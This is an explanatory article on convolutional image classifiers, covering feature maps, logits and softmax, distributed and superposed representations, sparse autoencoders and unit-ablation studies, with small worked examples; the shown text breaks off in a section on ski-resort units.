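# Distributed representations in convolutional networks, partial class probabilities and adversarial examples

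## From an image to class probabilities in a convolutional network

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A convolutional neural network does this with layers of small numerical filters, whose numbers are set by training on labelled pictures. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), reports that these networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020. Transformers, an architecture from language processing, have led since 2021. Convolutional networks are still competitive. *Modern Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes one called ConvNeXt that matches a family of vision transformers.

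A convolutional classifier typically spreads its evidence for a label over many internal units. It assigns some probability to every class, including the wrong ones. Someone with access to the network can usually find a change to the image, often too small to see, that makes a wrong class the most probable. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named such altered images adversarial examples. Understanding how these facts are related requires knowing the arithmetic that turns pixels into probabilities, which is mostly multiplication and addition.

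### Filters and feature maps

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A filter is a much smaller grid of weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and moves on to the next patch. The weights stay the same at every position, so the filter responds to its pattern wherever the pattern turns up. This operation is convolution. (Strictly it is cross-correlation, since true convolution flips the filter first. With learned filters the difference is harmless, because training would simply arrive at the flipped version.)

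Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* gives an example small enough to work by hand. The image is a 3×3 grid with the numbers 0 to 8 in reading order, and the filter is a 2×2 grid with 0 and 1 above 2 and 3. In the top left corner, the sum is 0·0 + 1·1 + 3·2 + 4·3 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43. These four sums form a 2×2 grid, which is the filter's feature map.

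A filter with two weights, 1 and −1 side by side, shows more clearly what such a map is useful for. The textbook applies it to a white image (every pixel 1) with a black band (pixels 0) down the middle. The output is 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 everywhere else. When the image is turned on its side, the output is 0 everywhere, so the filter detects only vertical edges. Its weights can also be learned from just the image and the desired output. In one run that started from random weights, ten rounds of correction produced weights of 1.04 and −0.93.

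A real layer has many filters. Li and colleagues apply a 5×5 filter to a colour image of 32×32 pixels. The filter has 5·5·3 = 75 weights because it covers all three colours. It fits at 28 positions in each direction, so its feature map is 28×28. Six filters give six maps, and each filter of the next layer extends through all six. From here on, "unit" means one channel of a convolutional layer, and the feature map is its output. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses the word in the same way. In a fully connected layer, where every output depends on every input, a unit is a single neuron and its output is a single number.

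After the convolution comes the ReLU function (short for rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the two steps together:

f_k(x,y) = max(w_k · patch(x,y), 0)

Here w_k is the weights of filter k, and patch(x,y) is the piece of the input around position (x,y). The dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". In the edge example, ReLU keeps the 1s and turns the −1s into 0s, so the unit responds only to edges that run from white to black. Without a nonlinear step like ReLU, a stack of convolutions would compute a single linear function, however many layers it had.

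Pooling layers shrink the maps. The usual version cuts a map into 2×2 blocks and keeps the largest number in each, so a block with 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes a 6. Shifting a pattern by a pixel often leaves the result unchanged. Pooling also affects a unit's receptive field, the region of the input that can affect its output at one position. Without downsampling, this region is only 1 + L(K − 1) pixels wide after L layers of K×K filters, or 21 pixels for ten layers of 3×3 filters. Downsampling makes it grow much faster. First-layer filters tend to detect oriented edges and colour contrasts, while deeper ones respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

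### From feature maps to logits

Now take a photograph of 224×224 pixels and follow it through ResNet-50, one of the networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. The photograph is 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 64 filters of 7×7, which move two pixels at a time, and it produces 64 maps of 112×112. Pooling halves them to 56×56. Later stages take the maps down to 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7, while the number of units climbs to 2,048. (The network also adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, a shortcut that makes deep networks easier to train. Nothing below depends on it.)

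The convolutional part outputs 2,048 maps with 49 positions each. Global average pooling replaces each map with its average, which leaves 2,048 numbers, one per unit. These numbers form the final activation vector, h, which records how strongly each unit responded on average across the image, but not where it responded.

Lin and colleagues proposed this kind of pooling to replace the large fully connected layers then used at the top of most networks, which were prone to overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the test error was 10.41% with pooling and 11.59% with a fully connected layer in its place. Their last layer had one unit per class, and the average of that unit's map was the class's score. ResNet-50 has one more layer between the pooling and the scores, which computes each class's score from all 2,048 units, so the architecture doesn't assign any of these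 units to a single class.

The score of class c is its logit:

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

The list of weights w_c is the class vector of class c, with one weight for each unit, and b_c is a bias. A logit can be any real number. The entries of h are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative, and a unit can lower a class's logit only if its weight for that class is negative.

Because h_k is just the average of map k over its N positions, one can put the maps back into the formula:

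z_c = b_c + (1/N) Σ_(x,y) Σ_k w_(c,k) f_k(x,y)

A logit is a sum over units and image positions. In ResNet-50 it has 49 · 2,048 = 100,352 terms, plus the bias. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, added up the terms at each position to draw a map for each class. They summed over positions where the formula above averages, and set the biases to zero. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was strongest on the round upper part and the map for "palace" on the flat lower part. Both maps used the same unit activations and differed only in their class vectors.

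The split is exact only for this last step. Each f_k(x,y) is a complicated nonlinear function of a region of the picture that is usually much larger than one forty-ninth of it. Some networks don't allow the split. VGG-16, in which Bau and colleagues studied individual units, has three fully connected layers after its 13 convolutional layers, and because of the nonlinear steps between them, the logits can't be written as a sum over the last convolutional layer. The formula z_c = w_c · h + b_c still holds there, with h as the output of the last hidden layer.

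### A classifier with ten units

Two thousand units are too many to check by hand, so this example uses an invented classifier with ten final units, three classes and no biases. Its weights were chosen to give round sums. Suppose a picture of a cat gives each of the ten units an activation of 1.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from each of units 1 to 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Weight from each of units 7 to 10 | 0.1 | 0.45 | −0.1 |
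| Logit | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Probability | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |

The logit for cat is 6 · 0.6 + 4 · 0.1 = 4. For dog it is 6 · 0.2 + 4 · 0.45 = 3, and for truck 10 · (−0.1) = −1.

The last row comes from the softmax function, which turns any list of logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponentials of 4, 3 and −1 are about 54.6, 20.1 and 0.37, and their sum is about 75.1. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the probabilities. The class with the largest logit always has the largest probability. Since an exponential is never zero, even truck gets a nonzero probability.

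### The training signal

In a real network the weights come from training, and the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. Each training picture has one correct label. Write y for a list with a 1 at the correct class and 0 everywhere else; the loss is then

L = −Σ_c y_c log p_c = −log p_correct

With "cat" as the correct label, the loss in the example is −log 0.727, or about 0.32. If the correct label had been "truck", the loss would have been about 5.3, because the network gave "truck" a very low probability.

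Training needs to know how the loss changes when a logit changes. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* derives it in two lines. Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives

L = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_correct

and the derivative of the first term with respect to z_c is exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_c again. The second term contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. So the gradient is

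∂L/∂z_c = p_c − y_c

or, for all classes at once, p − y. For the cat picture that is −0.273 for cat, 0.268 for dog and 0.005 for truck. Training moves against the gradient: it pushes cat's logit up, dog's down by nearly as much, and hardly touches truck's. Each wrong class takes a correction equal to the probability it received.

As *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) points out, the loss would reach its minimum only if the network gave the correct label a probability of 1, which no finite logits can produce. An image that the network already classifies correctly therefore continues to change the weights during training, though by less and less.

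Training also adjusts many weights at once. The gradient for a single weight is (p_c − y_c) · h_k, the class's error times the unit's activation. In the example all ten units have activation 1, so one training step with a step size of 0.1 raises all ten of cat's weights by 0.027, including those from units 7 to 10, which favour dog. It lowers all ten of dog's weights by about the same amount. Together, these changes raise cat's probability from 72.7% to 82.0%. In a full network, the same error signal also travels back through the earlier layers and adjusts their filters.

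Szegedy and colleagues describe the output of a network trained in this way as a conditional distribution, meaning the probability of each label given the picture. Training is meant to produce these probabilities, but one has to measure whether labels assigned 73% are correct 73% of the time.

### Margins

Percentages are awkward to reason with, because each depends on the logits of all the classes. The ratio of two probabilities is simpler. For any two classes s and t, the sum in the denominator of the softmax cancels:

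p_s / p_t = exp(z_s) / exp(z_t) = exp(z_s − z_t)

and taking logarithms gives

log(p_s / p_t) = z_s − z_t

The difference z_s − z_t is the margin between the two classes. Between cat and dog it is 1, so cat is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as dog. Between cat and truck it is 5, so cat is about 148 times as probable as truck. If truck's logit rose from −1 to 4, cat would drop from 72.7% to about 42% and dog from 26.8% to under 16%, but cat would still be 2.7 times as probable as dog. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

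The margin is also easy to trace back to the units, since the difference of two weighted sums is another weighted sum:

z_s − z_t = (w_s − w_t) · h + (b_s − b_t)

With the original weights, units 1 to 6 each add 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to cat's lead over dog, for a total of 2.4. Units 7 to 10 each subtract 0.35, for a total of 1.4, which leaves the margin of 1.

The network's answer is "cat", but it is not obvious which unit decided this, or whether any single unit did. Dog and truck are both wrong, yet dog gets more than a quarter of the probability and truck gets half a percent. Cat's score is only 1 higher than dog's, and that lead is built from ten separate contributions. How small a change in the units, or in the pixels behind them, would make the answer "dog"?

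## What it means for a representation to be distributed

In the ten-unit classifier, six units favoured cat over dog and four favoured dog over cat. This describes the weights but doesn't specify what the units represent. Units 1 to 6 could be six copies of one ear detector, or they could detect six different parts of a cat. Or perhaps none of them detects anything recognisable alone, and ears show up only in a combination of all six. People call all of these arrangements "distributed", but a unit's failure has different consequences in each.

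### Local, sparse and dense codes

The usual definition comes from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). A local representation has one unit for each item it represents. In a distributed representation, each item corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. Both conditions are necessary. *Sparse coding* (Földiák and Endres, 2008) still counts a code as local when a small group of units stands for one item, if no unit in the group serves any other item.

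Distributed codes also differ in how many units are active at once. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, sorts codes by this fraction. In a dense code about half the units are active on average, and in a sparse code only a small fraction are. Four units that can only be on (1) or off (0) are enough for an example of each:

| Code | Cat | Dog | Truck | Available patterns | Units active on average |
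|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1000 | 0100 | 0010 | 4 | 25% |
| Sparse distributed | 1100 | 0110 | 0001 | 10 | 40% |
| Dense distributed | 1101 | 1110 | 0010 | 16 | 50% |

The sparse code here uses every pattern with one or two units on, and the dense code uses every pattern there is. (Four units leave little room between local and dense, so 40% isn't very sparse. With 100 units, a code with exactly five active at a time has about 75 million patterns, while a local code has 100.)

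The overlap between patterns matters most for a classifier. In the local code, cat and dog share no active units, so nothing that a later layer learns about cats carries over to dogs. In the other two codes, they do share units. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning strengthens the connections from the units that are active for "chimpanzee". Many of these units are also active for "gorilla", so the network's estimate of how likely gorillas are to like onions also rises. This transfer is called generalisation when it helps and interference when it does harm, but the mechanism is the same. The training step in the ten-unit classifier also had this effect, because it raised cat's weights from every active unit, including the four that favour dog.

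Overlap also limits how many things a layer can represent at once. Turning on the dense patterns for cat and dog together gives 1111, which may already stand for something else. According to Földiák, a local code can represent any number of items at once, a sparse code several, and a dense code only one.

Hinton and colleagues show with a small calculation that a group of units can encode a feature more accurately when each unit responds to a wider range of values. Suppose that a feature has k continuous parameters, such as position and orientation, and that each of n units is active whenever the feature falls within a zone of radius r. As the feature moves, the pattern of active units changes every time it crosses the boundary of a zone. It crosses more boundaries when the zones are larger, and the accuracy of the code is proportional to n·r^(k−1). For an edge in three-dimensional space,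 which has six parameters, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. The calculation assumes that features are far apart. If several features fall within one zone, the pattern no longer shows which combination is present.

### Spread, pooling and duplication

"Distributed" can mean that a feature spans many units, that a class draws on many features, or that several units carry the same information. Small examples show that each can be true without the others.

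A feature can span several units. Suppose two units both respond to brightness b and fur f, where b is at least as large as f. Unit 1 has the activation b + f and unit 2 has b − f, so neither is negative, and half the difference between them is f. One unit alone can't reliably indicate fur, because a high value of unit 1 could come from a furry animal or from a bright picture. If "cat" depends only on fur, the class uses a single feature, even though that feature spans two units. The two units are also not redundant, since removing either one makes it impossible to separate fur from brightness.

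A network could have four units that detect ears, whiskers, fur and a tail respectively, and a cat logit that adds up their activations. The class depends on four features, but each feature has its own unit. If the features vary independently, no unit duplicates information carried by another.

Finally, suppose all four units are copies of one ear detector, and the cat logit is computed from their average. Any one unit then carries all the information in the four, and the class still depends on one feature. Duplication can make a network robust with few extra units. Földiák points out that if a unit works 99% of the time, two copies with independent failures raise the reliability to 99.99%. So a network that survives damage doesn't necessarily have a distributed code.

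A trained network can combine these arrangements. Hinton and colleagues trained one to map 20 written words to their meanings through 20 intermediate units. Each word could have had its own unit, but training produced a code in which each word involved many units. Removing any one unit typically caused slightly more errors on several words, rather than the complete loss of one word. In 10,000 such tests the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

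We would need to compare the ten-unit classifier's activations across many pictures to tell which arrangement holds, because the table of weights and a single picture of a cat aren't enough. Units 1 to 6 are probably copies if they always rise and fall together, but they carry different information if they vary separately.

### More features than units

The obvious way to find out what a unit represents is to collect the images that activate it most, but sometimes these images don't fit a single category. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) shows an example from deep in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that interpretability researchers often use as a test case. The unit's top images show dog noses, metal poles and perhaps some boats. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

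A layer can have polysemantic units even when it has enough dimensions to represent each feature separately. In the brightness and fur example, both units are polysemantic, yet their sum gives brightness and their difference gives fur, without error. The features lie along directions that don't coincide with the units. A direction is a weighted combination of units, and a single unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

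With more features than units, the features no longer fit so neatly. A layer of n units has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. This is superposition. (Usage is loose, and some authors apply the word to polysemantic units in general.) Suppose that feature i is present with strength a_i and has the direction v_i, a list of weights with length 1. The activation vector is then

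h = Σ_i a_i v_i

and the natural way to read off feature j is to take the dot product of h with its direction:

v_j · h = a_j + Σ_(i≠j) a_i (v_j · v_i)

The first term is the strength of feature j. The sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction isn't at right angles to v_j.

The smallest case has three features in two dimensions. Their directions can be 120° apart, at (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). The dot product of any two is −0.5, so each feature's reading is its own strength minus half the combined strength of the other two.

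| True strengths | Readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, −0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the reading is perfect. With two features present, both readings drop by half. The third row comes from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). All three features are present, but two of them read as zero. No method of reading h could recover them, because the three directions add up to zero. Adding the same amount to all three strengths therefore leaves h unchanged, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation vector as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

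Superposition therefore works well when few features are present at once. This is also the condition under which Hinton and colleagues' broad zones work.

ReLU removes only negative interference, so removing positive interference requires a threshold. Black and colleagues describe how this could work. Unit A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and unit B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later unit that computes max(A + B − 1, 0) responds to a car wheel, which activates both units, and stays at zero for a cat's ear or a dumbbell alone. However, a photograph of a cat next to a dog also activates both units, so the later unit would respond even though the photograph contains no wheel.

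Real layers have far more than two dimensions. In a layer of 2,048 units, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.02 in magnitude, so one active feature barely interferes with the reading of another. The interference adds up as more features become active, and with 100 features active at strength 1 in random directions, the total in one reading would typically be around 0.2.

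### Are single units special?

If features can lie along any direction, there may be no reason to look at single units. Szegedy and colleagues tested this in the paper that introduced adversarial examples. For a direction v, they searched images the network had not seen in training for those with the largest v · h. When v picks out a single unit, these are the images that activate that unit most. They compared the top images for single units with those for random directions.

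In a network for handwritten digits, the images that most activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom. The images that scored highest along one random direction had either a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet network with five convolutional layers, the photographs for random directions also looked about as coherent as those for single units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the units are no better than a random set of directions for finding out what a layer represents.

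Coherence was judged by looking at the images, without a score. This test is also easy to pass. A trained classifier tends to give images of the same kind similar activation vectors, so the images form clusters. The top images for almost any direction are likely to come from the clusters furthest along it, so they will look alike.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a measurement. They assembled images with labels, mostly for individual pixels, covering 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They then enlarged the unit's feature map to the size of the image, marked the region above that level, and compared it with the region that carries a given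 label, such as "dog":

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

IoU stands for intersection over union, and the pixel counts are totals over the dataset. If the unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label covers 1,000 and they share 500, the score is 500/1,500, or about 0.33. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04, and if several concepts pass, it gets the label of the highest-scoring one. The cutoff is lenient, since two regions of 1,000 pixels need to share only 77. Zhou and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not how networks rank. For interpretable units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 71% of human raters' votes approved the automatic labels, compared with 91% for labels that people had written.

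Zhou and colleagues ran the rotation test on the 256 units of that layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They multiplied the activation vector h by a random rotation matrix Q. Rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so Qh contains the same information as h, but each new coordinate is a mixture of all 256 units. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if every direction were about as meaningful as any other. Partial rotations caused smaller drops. Over ten repetitions, the full rotation also reduced the count in networks trained on ImageNet or on a second collection of scenes.

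The rotation barely reduced classification accuracy. In one check, Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above the rotated one and got 51.7%, against 51.9% without rotation. Therefore, we can't tell from a network's accuracy whether its units have recognisable meanings.

Some of the rotated directions still had convincing top images. One looked like a head detector, but it scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit. This probably explains much of the disagreement between the two experiments. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a few images at the extreme of each direction, where almost anything seems coherent. Their result shows that coherent top images don't prove a unit has a special role. It is much weaker evidence that units and random directions are equally meaningful, and the rotation test is direct evidence against that claim.

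The rotation test keeps only the best label for each unit, so it can't show that a unit has just one meaning. It also can't detect any concept missing from its list of 1,197 concepts. Finally, it compares units with random directions, which are a weak baseline.

Units may do better because ReLU acts on each unit separately. In a purely linear network, one could rotate a layer and undo the rotation in the next without changing the computation, so no set of directions would stand out. Black and colleagues describe the hypothesis that functions like ReLU make independent features more likely to line up with units. Polysemantic units show that this alignment is far from complete.

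Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, compared single units with a stronger alternative. They chose 80 units from ResNet-50 and, for each, took the 300 images that activated it most. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to compute ten directions from the whole layer's activations on these images, and kept the direction that was most often dominant. In each trial, human participants saw nine images that strongly activate the unit or direction and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two further images belonged with the strong ones.

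Participants chose correctly in 83.5% of trials for the learned directions and 78.8% for single units, where guessing would give 50%. In some trials the answer was obvious from the categories alone, for example because the weak images were all of monkeys and the strong ones were not. In a second experiment that tried to match the categories, the scores were 85.1% and 76.2%. The advantage of learned directions was larger in deeper layers. Colin and colleagues caution that the task measures how visually coherent a set of images is. People may sort images correctly without understanding what the network responds to.

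The tests and networks differ, but the results suggest that random directions are the least interpretable, single units are more interpretable, and directions found by search can be more so still.

### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the recent work searches for such directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to reconstruct the activation vectors of a layer from a longer list of numbers, most of which must be zero for any one input. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard equations:

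f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

The list f has more entries than h. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction ĥ. The second part, weighted by the constant λ, penalises every nonzero entry of f. Apart from the bias, the reconstruction has the same form as the superposition formula, with each column of W_dec as a feature direction v_i and f_i as an estimate of the strength a_i. The method uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each direction represents.

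*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the early layers of a convolutional network. Earlier researchers had catalogued units there that detect curves, but the catalogue had gaps. The paper reports directions that fill some of these gaps, so the features were present although no single unit represented them. Some units that had seemed meaningless contributed to interpretable features, and the autoencoders split some polysemantic units into parts with clearer meanings. This is fairly direct evidence of features that span several units, although it comes from one network.

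Features may span several layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of what it calls cross-layer superposition. An autoencoder trained on activations from only one layer would recover only part of such a feature.

It is hard to tell whether the directions that an autoencoder finds are the features that the network uses. Cui and colleagues studied this in a simplified setting where the true features are known. Their autoencoder has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. They also assume that overlapping features come in regular arrangements, such as opposite pairs or the 120° triangle. Under these assumptions, the best autoencoder takes the dot product of its input with each true direction and applies ReLU, which is how the readings in the table above were calculated. So even an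 autoencoder that has found the right directions turns strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 into readings of 0.3, 0 and 0.

The autoencoder can also rank features in the wrong order. In another of Cui and colleagues' examples, one feature has a dimension to itself and two others point in opposite directions along a second dimension. With true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the autoencoder's estimates are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the first feature appears strongest when the second actually is. Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact as features become extremely sparse, so that at most one is likely to be active at a time. A photograph of a street is unlikely to meet that condition, because it contains wheels, windows and faces together.

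*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another problem with trained autoencoders, feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its direction. For instance, a "dog" feature might stay at zero for poodles because a separate "poodle" feature covers them. Cirillo and colleagues add that an autoencoder may not learn a feature for the concept of interest at all. Failing to find a concept in an autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

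The names people give to features can also be wrong, often because they too are based on top images. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, examined this in two systems that combine a vision network with a language model. The vision networks were transformers, but the problem doesn't depend on the architecture. To get the language model to describe a feature, the researchers either gave it the feature's top images with the active regions highlighted, or gave it a blank white image and added the feature's direction to the vision network's activations.

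They then inspected the 300 features on which the two methods differed most. With top images, 125 descriptions in each system named an animal when the feature responded to the background. For example, one feature for dense, thin branches was described as a bird on a branch. Hiding everything outside the active regions reduced these mistakes to 23 in one system and 19 in the other, and the blank-image method produced none. But the blank-image method did worse on most of their other quality measures, and the best descriptions overall came from combining the two methods.

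Another approach is to change the classifier itself. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) argues that a two-layer autoencoder is limited in how well it can condense a dense activation vector into a few features, and presents a convolutional network that produces sparse features as part of its normal operation. Cirillo and colleagues describe a related technique that inserts extra layers into a convolutional network to split its polysemantic units while keeping performance comparable. These networks' features are easier to study, but they don't show how an ordinary network arranges its features.

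All of these methods assume that a direction has a fixed meaning, which is only approximately true. Black and colleagues scaled up all of a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar by the same factor. The activation vector still pointed in the same direction, but the network's answer changed to "cheetah". Units in later layers have thresholds, and stronger input pushes some of them across. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only within a certain range of strengths, and the idea of features as directions does not specify that range.

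## Whether any single unit decides the label

The ten-unit classifier puts "cat" ahead of "dog" by a margin of 1. The obvious way to measure how much one unit matters is ablation, which means forcing its output to a fixed value, usually zero, and seeing what the network loses. The effect of ablating any unit is easy to calculate here because each of units 1 to 6 adds 0.4 to cat's lead and each of units 7 to 10 subtracts 0.35.

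| Units removed | Cat | Dog | Truck | Margin of cat over dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 1 |
| One of units 7 to 10 | 78.9% | 20.5% | 0.6% | 1.35 |
| One of units 1 to 6 | 64.0% | 35.1% | 0.9% | 0.6 |
| Two of units 1 to 6 | 54.2% | 44.4% | 1.5% | 0.2 |
| Three of units 1 to 6 | 43.9% | 53.7% | 2.4% | −0.2 |

Removing one of the cat-leaning units lowers the classifier's confidence in "cat" but doesn't change the label. Removing one of the dog-leaning units raises that confidence. The label changes to "dog" only after three of the six cat-leaning units are removed.

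It would be odd to conclude that the third unit decided the label, since any three of the six would do, in any order. For a unit k in the final layer, removal puts class t ahead of class s if

(w_(s,k) − w_(t,k)) · h_k > z_s − z_t

that is, if the unit contributes more to the margin than the whole margin is worth. So the outcome depends on the margin as much as on the unit. Suppose another picture gave cat a lead of only 0.3, with the same contributions from units 1 to 6. Removing any one of the six would then change the answer, and all six would count as decisive.

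This formula doesn't work for earlier layers, because the layers above them respond nonlinearly. Researchers instead run the damaged network on thousands of pictures and count its mistakes. Much of the disagreement about single units arises because researchers count different kinds of mistakes.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured performance over all classes together. They studied a fully connected network for MNIST handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. In their main test, cumulative ablation, they removed more and more units in random order and plotted the remaining accuracy. The faster the curve falls, the more the network relies on single units.

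Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only learn by memorising the training pictures. As units were removed, these networks lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on the true labels. The comparison uses accuracy on the training pictures, because a network can't generalise from random labels. The researchers suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be in use. Adding random noise to all units had a similar effect, so the difference isn't confined to the directions of single units.

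False labels aren't necessary for the effect. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, resistance to ablation and test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.914. (A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.)

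Morcos and colleagues then asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the important ones. For each unit they computed a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for bedrooms and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

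Morcos and colleagues tested whether removing more selective units does more damage to a network. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others. The team concluded that trying to understand a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

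When there are many classes, a unit can score high on the index even if it responds to several of them. A unit that responds equally to ten of 365 classes, and never to the others, still scores 0.95. Morcos and colleagues also note that a unit with a little information about every class would score low. They repeated the analysis with mutual information, which should detect such units, and got similar results.

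### Damage to single classes

Removing a single unit can barely change a network's overall accuracy but greatly reduce its accuracy on particular classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single units from networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in the last convolutional layer of a Places-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

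Such losses barely change overall accuracy because it is an average over 365 classes. Each class has the same number of test pictures, so each counts equally. A 50-point loss in one class lowers the average by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. The losses for "youth hostel" and "bedroom" together lower it by about 0.1. Some classes also gain slightly when a unit is removed, as cat did when the ten-unit classifier lost a dog-leaning unit, and these gains offset part of the losses.

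For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. With 365 classes, almost any change to a network will look bad for the worst-affected class, so Zhou and colleagues ran a comparison. They rotated the layer at random, removed one of the new directions, and rotated back. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a unit typically did. The two kinds of removal differed far less in their effect on overall accuracy. This fits the rotation test described earlier, in which units matched recognisable concepts better than random directions did.

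Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the earlier result about selectivity. Removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the class that suffered most. Selectivity is therefore a poor guide to a unit's overall importance and a reasonable guide to its importance for particular classes. A unit's attributes also helped to predict which class would suffer most. A simple model trained on three AlexNets picked the right class for 38% to 39% of the units in two others, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

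Removing several well-chosen units does much more damage than removing one. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

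Bau and colleagues took this further with a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on that class. They ranked the units on training pictures and measured the loss of accuracy on others, so a unit couldn't rank highly just because of chance features of the test pictures. For "ski resort", the top four units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

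They measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from everything else. Ordinary accuracy would be useless for this. Ski resorts make up one picture in 365, so a program that always answered "not a ski resort" would be right 99.7% of the time. Bau and colleagues used a balanced measure, which gives ski resorts and all other scenes equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of ski resorts accepted + share of other scenes rejected)

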